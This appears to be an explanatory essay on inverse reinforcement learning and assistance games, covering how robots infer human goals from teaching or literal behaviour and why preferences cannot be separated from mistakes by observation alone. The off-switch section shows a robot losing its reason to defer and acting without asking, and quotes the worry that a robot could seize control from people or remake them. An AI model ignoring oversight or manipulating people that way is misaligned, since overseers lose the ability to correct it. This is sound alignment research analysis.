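In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it. In their first experiment, online participants moved a marker across a grid to one of three goals. One group earned money for reaching the goal, and the other earned money based on how well a partner did after seeing only their moves.

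Someone heading for the upper right corner can go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first is less clear, because a person heading for the lower right corner would do the same. On trials where one route was clearer, the people who were showing took it 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. The model had not predicted that they would also take swerving routes to the lower right corner about three times as often as the others, perhaps to emphasise the direction they meant.

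The second experiment had 60 participants, two of whom the researchers excluded because of missing data. Reaching a yellow tile earned 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Every participant knew which colours were safe and played one round with each reward function. The researchers told half of the participants that another person would watch their moves and apply the lesson to a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

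People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. On average, those showing the task returned 1.38 times to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Both groups scored about the same number of points. A standard IRL algorithm, which makes no allowance for teaching, learned the reward functions more accurately from the people showing the task.

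In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) later fitted models to each participant. A model that plans only to earn points adequately explained the people doing the task, but not those showing it. A model that also values changing an observer's beliefs explained the showing group much better. This supports the behavioural prediction that people choose more revealing actions when someone is learning from them. However, participants believed they were teaching another person, and people may teach a robot differently.

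### Which wrong assumption is worse?

A designer may not know whether a robot's users will try to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is safer to wrongly assume that users teach or to wrongly assume that they don't.

In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to learn whether walking on the grass is. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to make the point. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot's belief that grass is allowed becomes

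(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

A pragmatic robot's belief that the grass is allowed drops to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. This conclusion is too strong if the person is literal. A literal robot makes the opposite mistake when the person is teaching, and concludes too little.

Milli and Dragan proved a ranking that holds in any game where both players share a payoff. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff of person H with robot R, and let the subscripts L and P mark the literal and the pedagogic or pragmatic versions. Then

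U(H_P, R_P) ≥ U(H_P, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_P)

The proof takes one step for each inequality. The pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. By definition, a pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does, which gives the middle inequality. Finally, the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot help. The proof does not require the person to be rational, as long as teaching does not make things worse.

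A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal person. Milli and Dragan concluded that the literal robot may be safer to build.

The ranking supports this for a designer who cares only about the worst case. But the designer chooses only the robot, so the useful comparison is between two robots working with the same person. Suppose the robot in the grass example then has to make a delivery past the same lawn. It scores −2 for keeping to the pavement, 22 for crossing grass that is allowed, and −12 for crossing grass that is forbidden. For a literal robot that has seen the person take the pavement, the expected score from crossing is 22/3 − 24/3, or about −0.67. That is better than −2, so it crosses whatever the person did. A pragmatic robot crosses only if the person did. The average payoffs are as follows.

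| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 5 | 10 |
| Literal person | 5 | 4 |

The four payoffs, in order, are 10, 5, 5 and 4, as the ranking requires. The literal robot has the better worst case, 5 rather than 4. But it earns 5 points less than the pragmatic robot if the person teaches, and only 1 point more if the person does not. The pragmatic robot therefore has the higher average payoff if the chance that the person teaches is more than one in six. Other payoffs would favour the literal robot, and the theorem does not determine which situation a designer is in.

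### The literal robot does as well with real teachers

Milli and Dragan then gave both robots the demonstrations from the second experiment by Ho and colleagues and had each robot guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. The pragmatic robot assumed a teacher who earns points on the grid plus a bonus whenever a literal robot's belief in the true reward function goes up. Milli and Dragan reused the settings that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) had chosen for this model in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* because the simulated routes looked similar to the human ones.

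As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people was less accurate than the literal robot with teachers. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The theory predicts that the pragmatic robot should be more accurate in this case, and it was when Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones. The problem therefore lay in how real teachers differ from the model.

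Some of the people in the showing group may not really have been teaching. Milli and Dragan found that the teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70.0% of that group, whereas the literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the people who were simply doing the task. When they then simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

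People might also switch between teaching and just doing the task. In a model of this, each move comes from the teaching model with probability α and from the literal model otherwise. With the best single value for the whole group, α = 0.5, the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated person had their own α, estimated from a real participant.

Variation between people therefore accounts for a loss of about ten percentage points. It does not explain the whole result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan inferred that people also depart from the teaching model in unidentified ways that do more harm to the pragmatic robot. The swerving routes in the first experiment were one departure from the model.

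They also found that mixing just 1% of either model into the other greatly improved the fit, which suggests that the pure models fit badly. This could happen only if people often made moves that the pure model treated as nearly impossible and the other model did not. A robot that applies Bayes' rule with a pure model can nearly rule out the true reward function after one such move.

Milli and Dragan tried to repair the pragmatic robot by giving it the mixed model, which predicts real teachers much better, but the robot's guesses did not improve.

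### Better predictions, worse inferences

A human model predicts actions from goals, but the robot uses it to infer goals from actions. Milli and Dragan constructed an example with nine observations to show that one model can be better than another at predicting actions but worse at inferring goals.

Their abstract example can be set in a kitchen. A person wants a sandwich three times, and fetches ham twice and bread once. They want soup six times, and fetch bread twice and tomato four times. Two models match for sandwiches but differ for soup.

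| | Ham | Bread | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a sandwich, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wants soup, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wants soup, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly. It assigns the nine actions together a probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times model B's (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵.

Now suppose a robot sees only the actions, starts each time with even odds, and has to infer the goals. Ham and tomato give the goal away under both models, so only the three times the person fetched bread matter. Under model A, bread is equally likely for both goals, so the robot gives the true goal a probability of 1/2 each time, and (1/2)³ = 1/8 overall. Under model B, bread suggests soup with probability 2/3. That is right twice and wrong once, so the overall figure is (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model B predicts worse but infers better. (Milli and Dragan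 print an exponent of 3 instead of 2 for the factor 2/3. That would give 8/81, which is below 1/8 and would reverse the result, but the correct value supports their claim.)

In this example, model B infers better because its mistake cancels a mistake in the robot's starting odds, which are even although the person wanted soup two thirds of the time. With the right starting odds, model A would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model B 16/125 (0.128), so model A, the better predictor, would also infer better.

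This explanation does not apply to the grid experiment. Every participant there played one round with each reward function, so the robots' prior of even odds was correct. But even with a correct prior, a model can predict actions better without inferring goals better. Bayes' rule uses only how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another. A model can predict better by capturing habits that people have whatever their goal, such as a tendency to wander, without changing this comparison. It can even get the comparison slightly more wrong and still predict better overall.

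Milli and Dragan note that one could instead fit the human model directly to the accuracy of the robot's inferences, but that this is much harder to compute because every adjustment must account for all possible reward functions.

### How people interpret a demonstration

Experiments with human learners can also test how much pragmatic interpretation helps. Ho and colleagues showed each of the 464 demonstrations from the grid experiment to new participants, who had to say which colours were safe. They told half of these participants that the demonstrator knew someone was watching and was trying to teach.

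Observers had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the demonstrator was teaching rather than behaving ordinarily. Telling observers that they were being taught multiplied the odds by only 1.14. In theory, telling them this should help when the demonstrator is teaching and mislead when the demonstrator is not, but the researchers found no significant difference in its effect. Observers who weren't told may have guessed that some of the demonstrations were lessons, which would make the measured effect of telling them smaller.

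Ho and colleagues (2020) report that the human answers followed the same general pattern as those of literal and pragmatic models given the same demonstrations. This looks more favourable to pragmatic interpretation than Milli and Dragan's result, but the two analyses used different scores. Ho and colleagues measured the probability given to the right answer for each colour, whereas Milli and Dragan counted how often the single best guess among eight reward functions was right.

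People also seem to check whether an action is meant to communicate before they read a message into it. In six word-learning experiments, *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* found that listeners drew similar conclusions from speech and from cues such as pointing, but stopped doing so when the speaker's gestures were not part of a deliberate attempt to communicate. A robot could try to make the same check. Ho and colleagues built an observer model that allowed for uncertainty about whether the demonstrator was trying to inform it, and the model rated people in the showing group as more intentionally informative. Such a robot would not have to fix one assumption in advance, but it would still need an accurate model of what teaching looks like.

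### The person's behaviour matters more than the robot's model

Malik and colleagues simulated the same kinds of mismatch a year before Milli and Dragan, in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. They varied whether the person taught, whether the person made Boltzmann errors, and whether the robot assumed each of these. The table gives the share of games in which the pair made the right meal.

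| | Pragmatic robot, expects no errors | Pragmatic robot, expects errors | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teacher, some errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal person, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal person, some errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

For every entry below 80%, Malik and colleagues report a spread of between 43 and 50 percentage points, about what one would expect from individual games that either succeed or fail. Small differences between entries therefore mean little. For example, when paired with a literal person who makes no errors, a literal robot that expects no errors scores 70% in the table and one of the pragmatic robots scores 74%. The literal robot has exactly the right model of that person, so no other robot can do better on average. The gap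 must come from chance or from approximations in the calculation.

The differences between rows are much larger. Averaged over the four robots, a person who makes errors gets the right meal 91% of the time if they teach and 41% if they do not. Averaged over the four people, the robots' success rates range only from 66% to 77%. Ho and colleagues' human observers also gained more from a better demonstration than from knowing how to interpret it. The main exception is the literal robot that expects errors, which fails a quarter of the time even with a flawless teacher. A literal robot that expects no errors does as well with teachers as the pragmatic robots do.

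Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot on a screen. Across all games, the pragmatic robot's advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). It was significantly more successful in the hardest version, which had five recipes, but each person played that version only once with each robot. Ten of the 12 preferred the pragmatic robot. Many said they behaved much the same way with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

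The pilot offers encouraging evidence that people will teach a machine. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the robot's assumption is wrong, because the researchers told participants which robot expected to be taught. Ten of the 12 participants also had technical backgrounds, so they may have understood this instruction better than most users would.

Milli and Dragan suggested that if the person's behaviour matters most, helping people teach may be more useful than making robots better at interpreting them. They thought simpler robots might turn out to be better because people can predict what they will learn. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study based on a similar idea. Participants correct a robot that has learned the wrong reward function. The robot asks for demonstrations in one of three ways: without any context, after acting out what it has learned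 so far, or with an explanation that refers to specific task features. It then learns from the demonstrations by a standard IRL method that does not assume teaching, so the study isolates the effect of better demonstrations.

### The case for a more responsive robot

Lazarski and Fisac answered Milli and Dragan in 2026, arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of that person is accurate. This gives the person more control over the outcome and makes the robot less likely to persist in an overconfident first guess. Lazarski and Fisac's only evidence is their analysis of the block-building game.

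We can use the same game to test the argument when the person does not teach. Suppose again that the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and that everyone is perfectly rational. The literal robot then always completes the tall shape. A pragmatic robot that expects a perfect teacher completes the wide shape after a block at the side and the tall shape after a block on top.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
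|---|---|---|
| Wants the wide shape, teaching or not | Always wrong | Always right |
| Wants the tall shape and teaches | Always right | Always right |
| Wants the tall shape and ignores the robot | Always right | Right half the time |

Lazarski and Fisac are right that the pragmatic robot is more responsive, but responding to a signal the person did not intend can be harmful. Someone who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot places a block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot takes that placement to mean "wide".

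If the robot's prior is correct and 20% of people want the wide shape, the literal robot builds the right shape 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape 100% of the time with users who teach and 60% of the time with users who ignore it, so it does better overall only if more than half of its users teach.

The argument for responsiveness is much stronger if the prior is wrong. In Milli and Dragan's proof, each robot is the best possible partner for the person it assumes, which requires its prior to match how common each goal is. Suppose the robot's prior is that 20% of people want the wide shape, but 50% actually do. The literal robot is right half the time, while the pragmatic robot is right 75% of the time even if nobody teaches, because everyone who wants the wide shape gets it, along with half of those who want the tall one. If people ignore the robot, the pragmatic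 assumption is better whenever more than a third of them want the wide shape.

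## Can preferences be separated from mistakes by watching behaviour?

Literal and pragmatic robots assume different rules for how people turn goals into actions, but each uses a fixed rule to infer the goal. A more cautious designer might want the robot to watch a person long enough to learn both what they want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of watching is enough unless the robot also makes assumptions it cannot check against behaviour.

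### Ambiguities that more data can remove

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each does not change which behaviour is best.

Other reward functions differ in ways that matter only in situations the robot has not yet seen. Suppose a café pays customers 0.9 for coming in and charges them 1 for leaving one step later. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 counts the later charge as 0.9, so it cancels the payment and they behave as if neither existed. A robot watching them cannot tell whether their reward function includes the payment and the charge. But a more impatient customer, with a discount factor of 0.5, would gain 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from each visit and would go more often.

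*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) measures this ambiguity, assuming that the person follows a close relative of the Boltzmann rule and that the observer knows how noisy the person is. In a world with 10 states and 3 actions, the observer has 30 rewards to find. The three action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the observer learns only two independent numbers per state, or 20 in total. The 10 unknowns that remain are the values the person places on being in each state. For example, the observer can see that the person heads for the café, but not whether they enjoy arriving or are looking forward to what comes next.

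Cao and colleagues also proved that observing a second person usually settles this. If two people have the same rewards but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their combined behaviour determines the rewards up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to further combinations of environments and discount factors.

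Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the robot will use its answer. Suppose a drinks machine has a button that gives tea or coffee with equal probability. A person who values each drink at 1 has the same reason to press it as a person who values tea at 2 and coffee at 0. A robot deciding whether to press the button for one of them doesn't need to know which person it is helping. But if the owner refills the machine with only coffee, the robot should stop pressing for the tea-lover and keep pressing for the other person. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved more generally that when rewards can depend on chance outcomes, data from one environment may give no information about how good an action is in another where the odds of its outcomes have changed.

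In all these cases the observer knows the rule that connects rewards to actions, and can make progress by watching people in more situations.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens when the observer does not know that rule. They call the rule a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy covering every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

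They made the robot's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows the person's whole policy and exactly how the environment works. It can predict every action, so further observation would teach it nothing. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Choosing a planner first does not help much, since any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function.

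Consider a person who always picks cake over salad.

| Planner | Value of cake | Value of salad | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the better option | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Perverse: picks the worse option | 0 | 1 | Cake |
| Indifferent to reward: always picks cake | anything | anything | Cake |

A longer menu does not help. If a person picks cake over fruit and fruit over salad, they may be choosing rationally and like cake best and salad least, or choosing perversely and like salad best and cake least. Both explanations predict the same choices from every possible menu, so no experiment with menus can separate them. In the café puzzle, by contrast, observing a customer with a different discount factor would have revealed the answer.

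To apply Bayes' rule, a robot that does not know the planner has to average over all the planners it considers possible, weighted by how plausible it finds each one. The rule gives no answer without those weights, and the person's behaviour cannot supply them.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, about corrupted reward signals, to show that a robot that can't rule out any reward function risks a large loss. Whatever the robot does, its loss under at least one reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss. Suppose one of cake and salad is worth 1 to a person and the other −1, and the robot can't tell which. A robot that always serves cake loses 2 if the person prefers salad. A robot that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever food the person prefers, and no other probability of serving cake gives a better worst case.

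### Why simplicity does not settle it

The perverse and indifferent readings look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore gave the robot a formal version of Occam's razor. They measured the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then described three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but contain no useful information about what the person wants:

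- a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.

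Suppose the shortest program that outputs a compatible planner-reward pair is a million bits long. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward makes the program output the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the added instructions take 200 bits in total, every degenerate pair is at most 200 bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

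Reversing a pair adds even less complexity, only two minus signs. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R). The reward −R swaps good and bad throughout, and the planner −p swaps them back and then does what p would have done. Yet a robot that acted on the reversed pair would work against everything the person cares about.

These results carry different degrees of certainty.

| Claim | Status |
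|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| A pair and its reversal are about equally complex | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| The true pair is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair | Conjectured |

A language is reasonable in this sense if it can express the conversions between pairs in short programs. Ordinary languages can, but somebody could design one where the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair, and choosing the simplest pair would then give the true one. Which languages should count as reasonable is an open problem.

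A hypothesis that is "nearly as simple" as another can also be far less probable. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so 20 extra bits count against it by about a million to one. Two minus signs might therefore be enough for the robot to reject a reversed pair. But which pair needs the minus signs depends on the language used to describe them. A language built to maximise rewards favours one reading of the cake-eater, and a language built to minimise costs may favour the other reading of the same person.

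Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time as well as its length. The planner that ignores rewards does just as well by that standard, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. Another proposal required the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it doesn't exclude a combination that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

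The case for the conjecture is informal. One study found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of product, along with every other bias. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and the same person's can change with the order of the questions. Finally, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to extract preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

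These are good reasons to think that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the behaviour it explains. If people really do act by applying a biased planner to a reward function, the shortest description of their behaviour may be a description of that process, which would already include the size of each bias. By the same style of argument, a physicist could propose an empty universe whose only law is that the events we have observed then occur, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws. The conjecture is therefore the weakest part of the argument, though the problem of the reversed pair does not depend on it.

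### What happens to the off switch

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the robot has a reason to defer to the person because it assumes that the person tends to approve good actions and block bad ones. Their formula for the deference incentive, Δ, also applies to a robot that does not assume this, but they did not work out that case.

Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to be rational or perverse, and that this has nothing to do with U, the value of the action. A rational person approves when U is positive, and a perverse person approves when it is negative. The chance of approval is then one half for every U, so waiting is worth E[U]/2 and

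Δ = E[U]/2 − max(E[U], 0) = −|E[U]|/2

For the action worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, Δ is −0.2, the same as if the person decided by tossing a coin, so the robot acts without asking. It would gain from waiting only if it were more than two thirds sure that the person is rational.

That calculation treats the robot's belief about U as separate from its belief about the planner. The two are linked if the robot learned about U by watching the person. Behaviour that suggests an action is good if the robot assumes the person is rational suggests the same action is bad if it assumes they are perverse, so reversing the planner also reverses the inferred reward.

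| The person's answer | Probability | U if the person is rational | U if the person is perverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 0.8 | +1 | −1 |
| Refuses | 0.2 | −2 | +2 |

If the robot finds both columns equally likely, an action is worth 0 on average whether the person approves or refuses it. Acting, waiting and switching off are all worth 0, so Δ = 0. The robot has no reason to resist or respect the switch, and even a tiny penalty for asking would lead it not to ask. In this version, however, the robot has an incentive to wait whenever it finds the rational column more likely. If it gives that column a probability of 0.6, waiting is worth 0.16 and acting is worth 0.08.

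The same ambiguity arises between two readings of the Boltzmann rule that are both more plausible than perversity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares machine learning with a branch of econometrics that uses the same formula for people who never make mistakes. In the economists' version, a person's taste for each option shifts between occasions for reasons only that person can see, and they always choose the option that is best for them at that moment. If the shifts follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look exactly like Boltzmann noise to an outsider.

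When someone usually takes coffee but sometimes takes tea, the tea may be a slip, or they may have wanted tea that day. The robot's reason to defer depends heavily on which it is. If the inconsistency comes from changing tastes, waiting is worth the average of ln(1 + exp(βU))/β, where U is now what the action is worth to the person on a typical day. For the same action as before, this gives the following values.

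| β | Δ if inconsistency is error | Δ if inconsistency is changing taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | 2.62 |

At β = 0.25, a robot that attributes the inconsistency to error overrides the person, while a robot that attributes it to taste has a strong reason to ask. Both robots assign the same probabilities to the person's choices, so observing more of those choices would not show which robot is right.

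Armstrong and Mindermann also worry about robots that can change what people do. Suppose a person buys more cake after seeing a manipulative advert. The advert may have given them a new preference that they now pursue rationally, or it may have pushed them into acting against the preference they have always had. Their behaviour before and after the advert fits both explanations. Milli and colleagues had argued that a helpful robot should sometimes disobey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann say "the darker side of that argument" is that the robot could score even higher, if it were able to, by taking control away from the person or remaking them into a perfect maximiser.

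### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some assumptions we did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which preferences are plausible and what counts as approximately rational.

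Assistance-game researchers were already making such an assumption by requiring β to be positive. Only the product of β and the options' values matters in a one-off choice, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. Experiments can refute the shape of the Boltzmann rule, but no choice a person makes can show that β is positive rather than negative. Lakatos expected researchers to revise auxiliary hypotheses in response to evidence, but behaviour cannot provide evidence about this one.

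A weak normative assumption can be enough to infer preferences from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The method assumes that drivers mostly choose sensible routes, and ignoring the possibility that they prefer congestion does little harm. The assumption is riskier where people are known to choose badly, as with addiction or retirement saving, because the robot then has to decide which choices reflect their preferences.

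Another approach is to look at more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything he could hold except four tens, and he has been playing with great confidence. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his manner that he has the tens. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would still have to know which part of her brain represented the cards, and that also takes interpretation.

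The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about using background knowledge. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A robot that already knows Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he made a mistake. De Font-Reaulx adds that values support one another. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, we can infer that she wants to avoid flu. From her concern for her health, we can also infer her preferences about things she has never encountered, such as a scorpion in her bedroom.

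This is a plausible account of how people narrow down the possibilities, and it would help a robot with ordinary errors like Ben's. The theorem still applies, though, because the account assumes that people generally pursue what they value. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its own worth plus the difference it makes to the chances of other valued outcomes. Reversing the sign of every value reverses both sides of that equation, so the values of a Miriam who wants flu and gets vaccinated against her own values fit together just as well. The robot also needs a way to know that Ben hates anchovies, and if it inferred this from watching him avoid them, that behaviour could also be a mistake.

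Asking people what they want does not remove the need for assumptions, because speech is also behaviour, and a complete policy includes everything a person would say. Someone who eats the cake and then says they wish they had chosen the salad has told us something that the choice alone did not. But a robot can learn from the remark only if it assumes that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. This is a good normative assumption because most of us would readily accept it.

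Beliefs make it even harder to separate preferences from mistakes, as Ben's can of anchovies shows. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's beliefs about the world as partly hidden too, and examines which actions remain possible in new situations given what the agent has done so far. The answer can be useful even when the agent's exact beliefs and goals are unknown.

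### What a fixed model can recover

If a designer fixes the human model, the robot can learn a lot, and sometimes more from a fallible person than from a perfect one. Someone who always takes the drink they prefer reveals only the order of their preferences, but if they follow the Boltzmann rule with a known β and take coffee 73% of the time, the robot can also infer how much they prefer it. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for the same reason, noisy comparisons between courses of action can determine a reward function more fully than error-free ones. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that real people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

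Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, showed how much an observer's inferences depend on the model of the person by studying people who are still discovering what they like. A new subscriber to a film service might try several genres before settling on thrillers. One of their models assumes only that such a person's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the favourite by guessing that the latest choice is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to reveal how much the person likes the other genres, because someone who has settled on thrillers may give no further evidence about comedies.

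Their other model assumes that the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a known β, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. The observer can then recover the strength of every preference from how often the person makes each choice, once the overall level of the rewards is fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this both for repeated simple choices and for tasks with many states. The observer learns more in this case only because the model makes a stronger assumption about how people choose.

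### Which came first

The early human models in assistance-game theory came before Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so they cannot have been attempts to escape it. The first teaching model, the noisy off-switch game and the work on obeying fallible orders had all appeared by May 2017. Armstrong and Mindermann posted their paper in December 2017, citing both the original game and the work on obedience, and published it at NeurIPS in December 2018.

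Researchers made the early changes to handle other cases, such as the toddler in the driverless car and the paperclip-maker who could do better by teaching. They were not trying to protect the theory from this theorem, and the changes do not protect it, because every one of these models specifies in advance how the person's choices depend on their goals.

The models by Malik and colleagues and by Cundy and Filan appeared after *Occam's razor* was posted but before the conference. Malik and colleagues' robot still has to know which rule the person follows, and the published version of *Occam's razor* cites Cundy and Filan's work as a treatment of one particular bias. Assistance-game researchers knew of the result by then, since Armstrong and Mindermann thank Russell and Hadfield-Menell in their acknowledgements. Russell later co-wrote the 2022 analysis of partial identifiability and the 2026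 paper on people who are still learning. Both papers assume a model of the person and derive what follows, so neither infers the planner and the reward together from behaviour alone.

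## How costly is a slightly wrong model of the person?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns a robot with no information about how people turn goals into actions. Designers usually have some, so they need to know how wrong their model of a person can be before the robot learns the wrong goal. Some tiny errors can reverse the robot's conclusion, even though some large ones are harmless.

### A bias that looks like noise

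Suppose a person chooses every evening between a snack now and a cooked dinner in an hour. They value the dinner at 3 and the snack at 2, and on reflection they don't mind the wait. But when hungry, they halve the value of anything they have to wait for, so the dinner seems worth 1.5. If their β is 1, they take the snack 62% of the time.

A robot watches them. It starts with even odds between the true goal and one with the values swapped, where the snack is worth 3 and the dinner 2. Its model assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 and leaves out the impatience. As with the coffee and tea, each snack multiplies the odds on "prefers the snack" by e (about 2.7), and each dinner divides them by e.

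| Evenings | Snacks | Dinners | Belief in the true goal | Belief if the robot knows about the impatience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 31 | 19 | 0.000006 | 0.99999 |

Random slips tend to cancel out over many evenings, but impatience always biases the person toward the snack, so more data makes the robot more confident of the wrong goal. Letting the robot estimate β would not help, because it would conclude that the person prefers the snack, with β = 0.5. That predicts snacks 62% of the time, which matches the data perfectly. If the robot later had both meals ready at once, it would serve the snack.

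### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which departures from three common human models do no harm when the robot has unlimited data. The weaker of their two standards for harmlessness requires the inferred and true reward functions to make the same behaviour optimal. The stricter one requires them to rank all possible policies in the same order, which matters if the robot may have to choose between second-best options.

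The three models are perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy. In the maximum-entropy model, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably. This model resembles the Boltzmann rule, but it can make a worse action more likely than the best one, for instance when the worse action leaves more ways to continue.

| The robot assumes | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
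|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

The Boltzmann model is therefore much more robust than perfect rationality. The robot in the snack example fails because the person's most frequent choice is not the best one. If the wait reduced the dinner's apparent value by only a tenth, the person would choose dinner 67% of the time. The robot would then identify the right meal but underestimate how strongly the person prefers it. Its conclusion flips when the reduction is a third.

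The result that a robot can tolerate a wrong β generalises what Milli and colleagues found for their maximum-likelihood robot. It doesn't extend to a robot that must act on a prior and a few observations.

### When a small error stays small

These conditions classify an inferred reward function as right or wrong, without measuring how wrong it is. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average amount by which the model's log-probabilities for the person's actions fall short of the true ones. Under one main condition, they proved that

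E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

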